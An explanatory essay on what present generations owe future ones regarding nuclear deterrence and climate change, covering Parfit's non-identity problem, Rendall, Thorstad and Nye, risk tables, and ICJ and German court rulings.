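Some of the danger from climate change is still a matter of chance. Nobody can predict who will die in a particular heatwave, and an ice sheet close to its tipping point may not collapse. If emissions endangered the ice sheet but it never collapsed, future people's complaint about that danger would again depend on whether a risk can wrong people it does not harm, though they would still have a complaint about the extra heat.

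Parfit argued that people in 2126 would almost always be mistaken in complaining that they would have been better off if earlier generations had burned less coal, because with a different energy policy they would never have been born.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Parfit argues that if a couple conceives a month later, their child grows from a different pair of cells and is a different person. Large policies affect who is born because they affect where people work, whom they marry and when they have children. During the British miners' strike of 1974, television closed down an hour early, which Parfit says changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. He also asks how many people alive today would have been born if nobody had invented the railways.

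The non-identity problem is the puzzle that a choice which changes who is born seems to harm none of the people it brings into existence. Derek Parfit illustrates it with a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child and gives him a poor start in life. If she had waited, she would have been a better mother, but to a different child. Her actual child would never have existed, so her decision was not worse for him, provided that his life is worth living.

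Parfit applies the puzzle to public policy by comparing two disasters. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of nuclear waste, which leaks two centuries later and kills thousands of people. The same people would have been born whether or not he checked the tank, so he clearly harmed them.

In the other, a community chooses between two energy policies. Kumar quotes the version from Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the riskier policy buries nuclear waste where no earthquake is likely for several centuries. This policy raises living standards over the next century, but much later an earthquake releases radiation, and thousands of people contract a disease that kills them at about 40. Their lives are still worth living, and other people would have lived instead if the community had chosen the safe policy, so the risky policy was worse for nobody.

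Fossil fuels raise the same problem. Burning less coal would change jobs, cities and journeys, and so change who is born. By 2126, almost everyone alive would be a different person than if we had not cut back. Continued emissions may be nearly certain to harm the people alive then, but cutting emissions would not have made those people's lives better, because almost none of them would have been born.

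Nuclear risk can take the form of either of Parfit's disasters. An officer who mistakes a false alarm for an attack in 2100 is like the technician, because his mistake kills people who already exist. A government that decides in 2026 to keep its weapons for decades is more like the community with the energy policy. *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation* (Rendall, 2011) describes a country that builds the bomb instead of a larger army. Young men who would have been soldiers take civilian jobs or work in missile factories, and meet different partners. Within a few generations, almost everyone alive is someone who would not otherwise have been born. After eight generations of peace, a war kills two thirds of the population, and everyone born afterwards struggles in a polluted world. If their lives are worth living, it seems they should be grateful for the bomb.

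A nuclear war would also change who was born, because it would kill many people who would have become parents and scatter the rest. People born after the war could not say they would have been better off without it, because they would not have existed.

A nuclear war next year would mainly harm people who are already alive and would have existed under any policy, so a government cannot use the non-identity problem to dismiss their complaint. The same is true of children alive today who will suffer more heatwaves. The problem is most serious for harms that come late, such as most sea-level rise or the long aftermath of a nuclear war.

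### Replies to the non-identity problem

Rendall argued in his 2007 article that the conclusion is too implausible to accept, since it would mean that squandering the world's resources harms nobody in the distant future. He also argued that the puzzle depends on future people having lives worth living. If life after a nuclear war were bad enough, people could blame earlier generations for creating the conditions in which they were born.

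The second reply probably covers few people. Famine after a large nuclear war would mostly kill people who were already alive when the war began. Some children born in the following decade might have lives not worth living, but those born fifty years later would probably be glad to be alive, as people in poor societies usually are. After a limited war, or with 2.8°C of warming, very few people would have lives that were not worth living overall.

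Parfit denied that wrongs require victims. He imagined two medical programmes that would each prevent 1,000 cases a year of a disability that leaves life well worth living. One treats pregnant women so that their children do not develop the disability. The other advises women to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have different children without the disability. Only cancelling the first would be worse for anyone. Parfit thought the two programmes equally worthwhile, and he was inclined to think a risky energy policy just as objectionable as the technician's neglect.

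He based this on the principle that it counts against a choice if the people who result from it have worse lives than other people would have had in their place. He applied it only to choices that leave the number of people the same, and admitted that he had not found a wider principle. This gap matters more for nuclear weapons than for climate change, because a large nuclear war could leave billions fewer people, while climate policy alters the number only somewhat.

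Another reply changes what counts as harm. Unruh (2024), in *On Axel Gosseries's What Is Intergenerational Justice?*, defends the view that people are harmed when they fall below some decent standard of living, even if they would otherwise not exist. Survivors of a nuclear war who lack food and medicine would then count as harmed. This view is harder to apply to people whom warming leaves comfortable but poorer than the people who would otherwise have existed. Unruh answers that the same standard can measure benefits, so a policy may distribute benefits unfairly without pushing anyone below it.

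The philosopher Axel Gosseries, whose book Unruh discusses, prefers to separate justice from harm, so that people can leave later generations an unjust share without harming them. Unruh replies that harming people presumably still matters. If one energy policy endangers people who will exist anyway and another endangers only people whom it brings into existence, both would be unjust, but only the first would also be harmful. Governments would then have a reason to care less about distant generations.

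Karnein instead holds that people have certain rights whoever they turn out to be. Suppose the person who plants a bomb under a kindergarten is a fertility doctor. While she is away planting it, her assistant uses embryos that she would have rejected, and four of the children who later die in the explosion grow from them. They exist only because she planted the bomb, but nobody would deny that she wronged them. Kumar argues similarly that a risk falls on people under a general description, such as "those who will live in the further future". If a couple refuse a drug that doctors warned them to take before conceiving, they have put their child at risk, whichever child they have and even if it is born healthy.

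Parfit objected that someone who is glad to be alive might waive such a right. Rendall answers by describing a housing shortage in which landlords offer unfit flats to anyone who gives up the right to a decent one. Each tenant who accepts may be glad to, but tenants as a group get worse homes than they should. The law therefore often stops people from signing such rights away. He argues that, in the same way, each future person may be glad to exist while future people as a group receive less than their share.

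This is a good answer to the claim that gratitude settles the matter, but it depends on what future people's share should be. Rendall accepts that this varies between theories of justice.

### The charge of exploitation

In his 2007 article, Rendall argued that people who rely on nuclear deterrence exploit their descendants, because they take the benefits and pass on the burdens. Exploitation usually means using someone, and nobody can use people who will be born in 2300. In 2011 he therefore considered it more accurate to say that the living exploit their position in time at later people's expense. Someone can also exploit a person who gains from the deal, as when a doctor charges an extortionate price for a life-saving operation.

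Rendall argues that deterrence fails the tests of three theories of justice. One is that of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that fair institutions are those that self-interested people would choose if they did not know what place in society they would have. Rendall asks what people would choose if they did not know whether they would be born in 1960, 2400 or 3700. He thinks they would reject both heavy use of fossil fuels and large nuclear arsenals. Deterrence might protect people for only a century or two before it failed, and the survivors and their descendants would then live with the consequences for thousands of years.

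His answer depends heavily on how long those consequences last. Suppose a person is equally likely to be born in any of the next thousand years, the yearly risk is 0.25 per cent, and the danger returns after each war. The chance of being born after at least one nuclear war is then about 63 per cent, but the chance of being born less than a century after one is about 21 per cent. Most of the cooling and ozone loss would pass within a generation, and rebuilding might take about four generations, so the lower figure is the better guide unless civilisation failed to recover. Even a 21 per cent chance might be too high to accept, but people making this choice would also want to know how many other wars deterrence had prevented.

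A second test is whether people leave later generations a fair share. Rendall compares the world to family heirlooms. A father who pawns them to buy champagne and caviar wrongs his child, even though the child has done nothing to earn them. Future people likewise deserve to inherit a liveable planet and what earlier generations have built. Warming makes this inheritance slightly worse for each later generation. By contrast, several generations may pass on the world intact, along with nuclear weapons that could later ruin it.

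The remaining test is total welfare. Deterrence might keep the peace for generations A to G, then fail and bring war to generation H. Rendall admits that deterrence might pass the test if only H suffered, since the gains of A to G might outweigh H's losses. H would also have enjoyed the peace until the war came, so it would have made the same bargain as the others and had bad luck. But generations born after H would suffer from the war without having enjoyed the peace.

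In the earlier example with invented numbers, deterrence was worthwhile for the living at a 0.5 per cent risk of nuclear war per generation, but not once the harm to later people was counted.

Even in generation H, not everyone made the bargain. Its children never chose deterrence, and people in countries outside the nuclear alliances face famine and fallout but, as Rendall notes, do not share the protection. Climate change has no generation H, because each generation lives with the warming that earlier people caused and adds more. Nobody can therefore blame the damage on having been born at an unlucky time.

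Counting average welfare instead of total welfare gives an odd result if a nuclear war kills everybody. The average might stay fairly high, because everyone who ever lived would have lived before or during the war. Rendall replies that human extinction is hardly an argument for deterrence.

### Later generations may benefit too

The most serious objection to the charge of exploitation is that later people also benefit if deterrence prevents great wars. If it prevents one in 2060, people born in 2100 will have cities, universities and families that the war would have destroyed. Rendall accepts that each generation benefits until deterrence fails, and that survivors of a limited nuclear war might continue to benefit. But he expects nuclear wars to recur, with the harm accumulating until a very large war wipes out nearly all the benefits.

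This objection gets stronger as the yearly risk falls. At 0.05 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear war would take about 1,400 years, or 55 generations, to reach one half. If deterrence also prevented conventional wars throughout that time, far more generations would gain from it than lose. Rendall would then have to show that the war's damage was large or lasting enough to outweigh those gains, as it would be if humanity died out.

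Deterrence might also give the world time to become more peaceful. Rendall cites the political scientist Kenneth Oye, who thinks the long Cold War stand-off helped make the Soviet Union more liberal. If trade and democracy need decades of stability to take hold, a badly managed attempt to cut arsenals could hurt later generations. Rendall takes this argument seriously but says governments that use it should be working much harder for peace. In the 2000 financial year, the United States spent only $16 million on direct support for democracy in Russia.

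He allows one exception to his argument. A people whose enemies intend to exterminate them might need nuclear weapons for the sake of their own descendants. He gives Israel as a possible case, but only if its enemies really had this aim and every alternative had failed.

In reply to the view that a government's duty is to its own citizens, Rendall argues that it may put them first but may not protect them at the expense of other countries or future generations. Similarly, a trustee who manages a child's money may refuse to give it to charity, but may not add to it by embezzling from another child. This comparison assumes that deterrence takes something from future people, so it cannot help to show that they lose anything.

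### Life and liberty

Joseph Nye objected that future generations may want more than survival. Since people today value life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, he asked, "why should we assume that the next generation would want only life?" People also accept some risk of death for other things whenever they get into a car.

Rendall answers that a driver risks only a few lives, whereas a nuclear war could damage the conditions of life for everyone who comes later. He cites an estimate by the scientists Carl Sagan and Richard Turco that humanity could last another 10 million years, by which time about a quadrillion people would have lived. The ideals of the American founders, by contrast, are only about three centuries old. Rendall asks whether the Crusaders, if they had possessed nuclear weapons, would have been entitled to risk destroying the world to keep Jerusalem Christian. He thinks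 people in 2500 will not much care who governed their country in the twenty-first century, but will care a great deal if they have to live in radioactive ruins.

Nye also worried that such reasoning would let future generations tyrannise the living. Rendall replies that fairness limits what the living have to give up. Nobody has to live in a slum so that their grandchildren can live in palaces, because that would also be unequal. But he asks states that have not built nuclear weapons to accept foreign rule rather than build them, which is a heavy demand even if it is fair.

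The example of the Crusaders is persuasive partly because few people now share their aims. Liberty may be a different kind of good, because free people can change their aims and correct their mistakes, including the mistake of relying on nuclear weapons. How long each loss would last also matters. McMahan expected Soviet rule to end eventually, but most of the damage from a limited nuclear war would also be temporary. Rendall's answer to Nye is strongest for a war that ended humanity, because extinction, unlike a loss of liberty, could never be reversed.

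## What each generation owes the next

One generation can do lasting good for the climate by itself, but its efforts to prevent nuclear war have lasting effect only if later generations continue them or no longer have the weapons. If governments halved carbon dioxide emissions for the next thirty years and then returned to the present rate, they would keep about 650 billion tonnes out of the air. The planet would be roughly 0.3°C cooler in 2326 than otherwise, even if nobody made any effort after 2056. If the nuclear powers halved the yearly risk of war for thirty years and then let it rise again, people born in 2326 would gain far less, because most of the years before their birth would be as dangerous as they are now.

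### Cutting emissions and repairing the damage

A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2027 warms the world of 2326 about as much as a tonne emitted in 2050. Early cuts still spare people living before then some of the heat, and they give the ice sheets less time to melt. If people postpone a cut, someone younger has to make it, and make it faster.

People in 2100 may burn the coal that today's generation leaves in the ground, in which case leaving it there would only have delayed the warming. A generation that wants its restraint to last therefore also has to give its successors a reason not to burn the coal, such as cheaper energy from other sources.

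People who have already emitted carbon dioxide can still reduce the harm. Removing a tonne from the air undoes most of the warming it would have caused, though not all of the sea-level rise. Where nobody removes the carbon, emitters can help people adapt, for example by building sea walls or developing crops that survive drought. Emitters can also compensate people who still suffer losses, but this is the weakest remedy because money cannot replace a life or a drowned island. Emitters cannot directly pay people who will be alive in 2326, but they can leave them a fund, a sea wall or machines that take carbon out of the air.

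Rendall (2011), in *Climate change and the threat of disaster*, argues that it is unfair and politically unrealistic to ask people alive today to pay the full cost of drastic emissions cuts. He wants rich countries to fund these cuts at home and in poor countries, but partly by borrowing or by diverting money from other investments, so that later, richer people share the cost. Suppose average income rises from 100 to 440 over a century, and a debt of 10 grows at the same rate, to 44. Repaying it would take a tenth of income at either date, but would leave 90 for a person today and 396 for a descendant.

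Borrowing resembles the buck-passing that Gardiner criticises, except that these descendants would receive a safer climate along with the debt. The plan depends on continued growth and on governments spending the borrowed money on cutting emissions. Rendall insists that borrowing must not become an excuse for doing too little, since later people could repay a debt more easily than they could cope with a disaster.

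States can compensate people for cancers and contaminated land from nuclear tests, but a year of nuclear risk without war leaves no damage to repair. After a large war, the governments responsible might no longer exist, so they have to meet most of their duties beforehand. Food stores and refuges, which Rendall mentions as ways to help some part of civilisation survive, are the closest equivalent to sea walls against rising seas.

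### Thirty careful years

The expected harm from nuclear weapons to later generations depends on the yearly risk of nuclear war, how many years the danger lasts, and how much damage a war would do. Each generation can work to reduce all three.

Lowering the yearly nuclear risk means making mistakes and rash decisions less likely. NTI warns that early-warning and weapon systems may be vulnerable to cyberattacks, which could mislead leaders who have only minutes to decide. Taking missiles off high alert would give leaders more time, but Rendall notes that states have not taken even this smaller step.

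The next table shows how much the number of years matters. It covers 300 years and assumes a yearly risk of 0.25 per cent, which matches the median expert estimate. It also assumes that abolition ends the danger completely.

| Policy | Chance of at least one nuclear war | Average years before the first war, out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 53% | 211 |
| Halve the yearly risk for 30 years only | 51% | 218 |
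| Halve the yearly risk for good | 31% | 250 |
| Abolish the weapons after 30 years | 7% | 279 |

Halving the risk of nuclear war for thirty years cuts the chance of war in those years from about 7 to 4 per cent, which matters a great deal to the people who live through them. But in about half of the cases where this prevents a war, another starts in the following 270 years, so the chance of war over the full 300 years falls by only two percentage points. Abolishing nuclear weapons after thirty years would leave the risk in the first thirty years unchanged but remove it for the remaining 270.

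In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad warns against judging present efforts by totals like these. He discusses human extinction, but his point applies to any recurring danger. People alive today can change the risk in their own century, and perhaps in the next few, but they have little control over the cumulative risk of the centuries after that.

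Thorstad disputes an argument by Bostrom. If a billion people could live on Earth at any time for another billion years, about 10 million billion more people would be born. Bostrom infers that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million lives. Thorstad replies that this is a cut in the cumulative risk over ten million centuries. To have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, humanity would have to bring the risk of extinction down to about 2 in a million per century and keep it there. Many writers who make such arguments put the present risk at 15 to 20 per cent a century, so this would be an enormous reduction.

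The 300-year table can easily be misread in the same way. A government that halves the yearly risk today does not by itself bring the total down to 31 per cent, because about eleven more generations would have to keep the risk just as low. If the present generation removed all nuclear risk for thirty years and the old risk then returned, the total would still be 49 per cent.

Thorstad also criticises many calculations for ignoring background risk, the chance that something else ends humanity later. If the risk of extinction from all causes is 20 per cent a century, humanity can expect to last four more centuries on average after surviving this one. If the risk is 1 per cent, it can expect 99. So a more dangerous future makes it less valuable to prevent any one disaster now, which is the opposite of what campaigners usually assume.

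The earlier estimate that a large nuclear war might cause an expected loss of 20 billion future lives assumed that humanity would otherwise last 10,000 years, with a trillion more people born. With a background risk of 20 per cent a century, only about 40 billion more people would be born, and the expected loss would fall to 0.8 billion. That is still a terrible loss, but it is smaller than the number of people who would go without food.

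*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a post on an effective altruism forum, replies that humanity may reach a state in which the chance of extinction is close to zero, for example with the help of very advanced AI. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that such a state is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else destroys humanity before it gets there. Preventing extinction now is then worth a hundredth of what it would be worth if safety were guaranteed, which is still an astronomical amount if the future could contain an astronomical number of people.

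A nuclear version shows why the reply works. If the risk of nuclear war is 0.25 per cent a year, the first war comes after 400 years on average. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that the danger will soon end for good, the average wait, counting only the next 10,000 years, rises to about 1,360 years (0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 400). The unlikely case in which the danger ends contributes 1,000 of those years.

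The reply is strongest for a war that would end humanity. After a smaller war, the survivors could still rebuild and make the world safe, so preventing it would not save all of those later years. Thorstad accepts that the argument for treating these risks as overwhelmingly important can survive if danger is high now but soon falls and stays low, though he doubts that it will. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether lasting safety is likely. A generation that makes lasting safety more likely does more for distant people than one that only reduces the danger in its own time.

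### Guardianship and reducing the risk step by step

Generations that keep nuclear weapons and pass them on could match the 300-year risk of abolition after thirty years, but only by cutting the yearly risk from 0.25 to 0.025 per cent from the start and keeping it there. Even then, their cumulative risk would reach 22 per cent after 1,000 years, while the total under abolition would still be 7 per cent.

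A single careless generation could undo most of this work. If the yearly risk rose to 2 per cent for 25 years, the chance of war would be about 40 per cent, several times the risk in all the other years together. Thorstad explains why nobody can rely on every generation to be careful. Each one bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, people are impatient and have limited concern for strangers, and nobody can punish a generation that has not been born yet.

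Stärk also rejects guardianship because it does not address the injustice to later generations. She wants a focused, sustained commitment to disarmament instead. This would include research into changes in security or international relations that might make nuclear deterrence obsolete. Meanwhile, states would build effective conventional defences to rely less on nuclear weapons. She also recommends using films and other popular culture to tell the public about nuclear winter again.

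Joseph Nye conditionally accepts nuclear deterrence for now. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), he derives five rules from the just war tradition, which concerns when war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it. Under these rules, states should treat self-defence as a just but limited cause, never treat nuclear weapons as normal, minimise harm to innocent people, reduce the risk of nuclear war in the near term, and try to rely less on nuclear weapons over time.

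He applies the last rule to American promises to defend Japan and South Korea. He thinks those promises are credible because American soldiers stationed there would be in danger too, so adding nuclear weapons on the Korean peninsula would be the wrong response to North Korea's growing arsenal. He also rejects policies that might strengthen deterrence but would provoke the other side, such as letting battlefield commanders decide when to use nuclear weapons.

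Nye does not think war must eventually happen, because events in one year can change the risk in the next. He compares human decisions to loaded dice rather than independent coin flips. The Cuban missile crisis frightened leaders in 1962, so war was less likely in 1963. This is a fair objection to any calculation that keeps the yearly risk constant. But a crisis can also raise the risk of war, by teaching leaders that threats work or by leaving two governments hating each other.

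In a newspaper article, Nye (2022) returned to Garwin's example, in which steady cuts keep the cumulative risk for all time to 5 per cent, and wrote, "We can live moral lives with that probability." Much slower cuts would also limit the total risk. If the yearly risk started at 0.25 per cent and fell by 1 per cent of its value every year, the total for all time would be about 22 per cent. But the fall would have to continue for centuries, which takes the same cooperation between generations as guardianship does.

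Nye and Stärk both want states to rely less on nuclear weapons, but Nye is more willing to accept some remaining risk. He thinks people owe their successors roughly equal access to life, liberty and other important values, which requires a high chance of survival but not zero risk. He regards abolition as a worthy long-term goal that nine rival states are unlikely to reach soon. He warns that a side that disarmed alone might embolden an aggressor and end up "both red and dead".

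### Fewer weapons, or none

In 2007 Rendall proposed that the United States and Russia adopt minimum deterrence, which means keeping only the few weapons needed to deter an attack. He suggested around 200 warheads each and wanted them to explore going lower. The figure came from a group of arms-control specialists who said it could almost as easily be 100 or 400. Defenders of deterrence believe that leaders fear losing even one great city. If so, Rendall argues, thousands of warheads add little. He notes that five could wreck the chain of cities from Boston to Washington, and that fifteen could kill as many Russians as died in the Second World War.

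A small arsenal has to survive a surprise attack, or the enemy may be tempted to strike first. Rendall suggests spreading the warheads among submarines that carry only one or two each. The nuclear strategists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press point out that American officials seriously considered nuclear war against the Soviet Union as late as the 1960s, so the mere possibility of retaliation may not deter everyone. Rendall answers that making such plans is different from carrying them out when Washington might be destroyed an hour later.

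His position does not depend entirely on this argument, because he thinks small arsenals would be better even if they made war more likely. He prefers an earlier war with limited damage to a later war with unlimited damage. In the earlier war, the generations that rely on the weapons would bear more of the harm themselves.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a large nuclear war did 20 units of harm to the people alive at the time and 80 to later people. If small arsenals doubled the chance of war but reduced the harm from a war to 12 units for the living and 8 for later people, the expected harm would rise slightly for the living and fall sharply for later people.

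| Arsenals | Chance of war in a generation | Expected harm to the living | Expected harm to later people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6% | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Small | 12% | 1.4 | 1.0 |

The living are slightly worse off and later people are much better off. This is hard on the children and the citizens of neutral countries who would die in the earlier war. The numbers also depend on the assumption that a small war has no further consequences. The survivors might then build large arsenals, as Rendall himself predicts if disarmament fails and leads to a limited war.

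Two hundred warheads each may also be too many. Rendall relied on an older estimate by Carl Sagan and Turco that a war on this scale would pose a far less serious risk to the climate. But in the Rutgers group's newer simulations, a war with 500 warheads, not many more than the 400 in these two arsenals combined, leaves 2.5 billion people without food. If the group is right about the soot, an arsenal that is tiny by Cold War standards can still starve much of the world.

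In 2022 Rendall therefore drew attention to Seth Baum's idea of "winter-safe" deterrence. A state could threaten cities with neutron bombs, which kill mainly through radiation and would start fewer fires if exploded high enough. Or it could threaten to knock out an enemy's electricity grid with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion. Rendall had dismissed neutron bombs in 2007, because Carl Sagan thought they could still start large fires and because people could shelter in cellars.

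Limits on the number of weapons are safer than promises about targets, since crews can retarget missiles within seconds. But the limits would have to be very low. Even the smallest war in the Rutgers simulations, with a hundred bombs, causes a famine, and a hundred bombs split evenly among the nine nuclear states would be about eleven each. If the Los Alamos team is right about the soot, the limit could be higher.

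If it lasted, abolition would remove both the yearly risk and the damage. Rendall's main objection is that disarmed states might rearm in a crisis. He thinks Pakistan, for example, ought to give up its weapons and accept defeat in a war with India rather than rebuild them, but surely would not. In a race to rebuild, safeguards would be poor, and a government that believed it was ahead might attack before its rival caught up. The war would probably involve few weapons, because neither side would have had time to make many, but the survivors would be unwilling to disarm again.

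If the danger of rearmament left a yearly risk of 0.05 per cent after abolition, the 300-year total would be 19 per cent, rather than the 7 per cent in the earlier table. Abolition after thirty years would still give a lower total than permanently halving the risk, as long as the yearly risk after abolition stayed below about 0.11 per cent. Nobody has a good estimate of that risk, because no nuclear rivals have ever disarmed together.

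Abolishing nuclear weapons becomes safer the longer states would need to rebuild them. Engineers learn some of the necessary skills from each other rather than from documents, so after some decades without weapons, states might need years to make them again. Rendall accepts that nuclear states should disarm if they could not rearm quickly, but doubts that anyone could be confident of this while states might hide warheads or continue research in secret. For now, he wants deep cuts that also lead towards abolition. He makes a partial exception for Britain and France, which have reason to consider disarming sooner because it is hard to name a rival that would make them rearm, and their example might discourage other countries from building the bomb.

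### Does distant harm count for less?

Economists often discount future costs and benefits, which means counting them for less than present ones. One reason is that a given sum of money matters less to a rich person, and Rendall's plan to share the cost of cutting emissions with richer descendants relies on this. The reason does not apply to deaths, because a death is as great a loss in a rich century as in a poor one. It also fails if a nuclear war leaves later people poorer.

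Some discounting reflects impatience, a preference for good things sooner and bad things later, and some reflects doubt about whether anyone will be alive to suffer the harm. The table shows how much a harm in 2326 would count compared with the same harm today.

| Reason for counting it less | Weight of a harm in 2326 |
|---|---|
| Impatience of 1% a year | 5% |
| Impatience of 3% a year | 0.01% |
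| Doubt, if the chance of extinction is 1% a century | 97% |
| Doubt, if the chance of extinction is 1 in 6 a century | 58% |

The last figure uses Ord's estimate of total existential risk this century and assumes that the risk never falls. Even so, discounting for that risk removes less than half the weight of a harm 300 years away, while discounting for impatience at 1 per cent a year removes 95 per cent.

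Rendall's 2011 article argues against discounting the future, and its case is especially strong against discounting out of impatience. If people in 2326 die in a famine that earlier generations caused, the date alone does not make their deaths matter less. Personal ties are a better argument for unequal treatment, since most parents put their own children before strangers. But they do not justify a steady yearly discount, because someone born in 2526 is hardly more of a stranger to us than someone born in 2326.

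The political theorist Avner de-Shalit holds that duties to help future people weaken as those people become more distant, but that even the most remote generations have a strong claim not to suffer enormous harm caused by earlier ones. Rendall says that nuclear deterrence fails this test. Large emissions might also fail it if they eventually raise the sea by several metres.

The possibility that nobody will be alive to suffer a distant harm is a legitimate reason to give it less weight. Thorstad cites projections in which birth rates stay low and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. That would reduce the number of victims of any distant disaster, but it would not weaken the claim of each person who does live. Governments can't fairly use a danger they create themselves as an excuse to give future harms less weight. If nuclear weapons make it less likely that anyone will be alive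 in 2326, governments should deal with the weapons rather than use that risk to justify emitting more carbon.

Discounting the future out of impatience would also lead a government to neglect slow climate harm more than nuclear risk. At 1 per cent a year, a metre of sea-level rise in 2326 would count for a twentieth as much as the same rise today. In the 300-year example without any change of policy, the expected harm from a first nuclear war would keep more than a third of its weight, because the war could come as early as next year. The government would still neglect the part of a war's damage that falls on later generations.

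### Future generations in court

Judges have considered both nuclear and climate risk. In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges recognised that the weapons could seriously harm future generations, mainly through radiation. They found that threatening or using them would generally break the law of war, but said they could not decide whether it would in an extreme case where a state's survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on this conclusion, and the president's casting vote decided it.

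The judges agreed unanimously that states must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. They set no date, and they declined to rule on the policy of deterrence. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, brought cases against all nine nuclear states for neglecting this duty. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan could proceed, because the other six states had not accepted the court's authority to hear them. In 2016 the judges dismissed all three, finding that no legal dispute existed between the parties when the Marshall Islands filed its claims.

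The court went much further on climate change in July 2025. The General Assembly had asked what the legal consequences are when states harm the climate, including for people of "the present and future generations", according to the United Nations' *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025). The judges answered that states can be legally accountable for their emissions and that those harmed may be entitled to reparations, according to Carbon Brief's *ICJ* (2025).

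Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on the Obligations of States* (2025) reports that the judges rejected some high-emitting countries' argument that the climate treaties took precedence in defining their duties. The judges also relied on the general duty to prevent significant harm across borders. States owe this duty to the international community as a whole, according to *A landmark climate verdict*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Advisory opinions are not binding, though courts and governments often follow them.

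In March 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court based a ruling directly on the way climate harm accumulates. Young people and others had challenged the country's 2019 climate law, which set yearly emissions limits only up to 2030. The judges reasoned that because warming depends on total emissions, Germany has a limited amount left to emit, and the law allowed people to use up most of it by 2030. After that, the government would have to cut emissions so sharply that it might restrict almost every kind of freedom. The judges ordered parliament to plan the cuts after 2030, and parliament soon moved the climate neutrality target from 2050 to 2045.

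The winning complainants were living people who expected to face those restrictions themselves. The German constitution obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life for future generations too, but the judges did not treat those generations as already holding rights. Verfassungsblog's *The Struggle Is Now* (2025) calls the use of future generations in climate cases unclear and inconsistent. The anthropologist Hirokazu Miyazaki points out that what one generation owes the next is not a standard question in international law, though it may lie behind many of the field's problems.

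The German case supports Stärk's warning against copying climate lawsuits. A lawyer can show that emissions in 2026 reduce what people may emit in 2040, but nobody can show that a year of nuclear risk that passes without war in 2026 uses up anything those people will need. A young plaintiff could argue that the weapons endanger her now, but she would be complaining about present risk, not a burden passed on to her.

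The climate approach fits better where nuclear harm accumulates, and people living with fallout can ask for compensation or cleaner land. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons recognises this kind of harm, and its preamble calls for education about the risks to current and future generations, according to the University of Duisburg-Essen's *Challenging hierarchies in the nuclear order*. But no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty.

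The duty to prevent harm across borders may be more useful against the risk of nuclear war than an argument about a shrinking budget. The International Court of Justice recognised that duty in its 1996 and 2025 opinions, and a state can breach it by failing to take care, even before any damage occurs. A plaintiff would still have to persuade judges that the yearly risk of nuclear war is high enough to count, when experts cannot agree on how high it is. The nuclear states would reply that their weapons make other wars less likely, and the judges would have to weigh the uncertain risk of those wars against the uncertain risk of a nuclear one.
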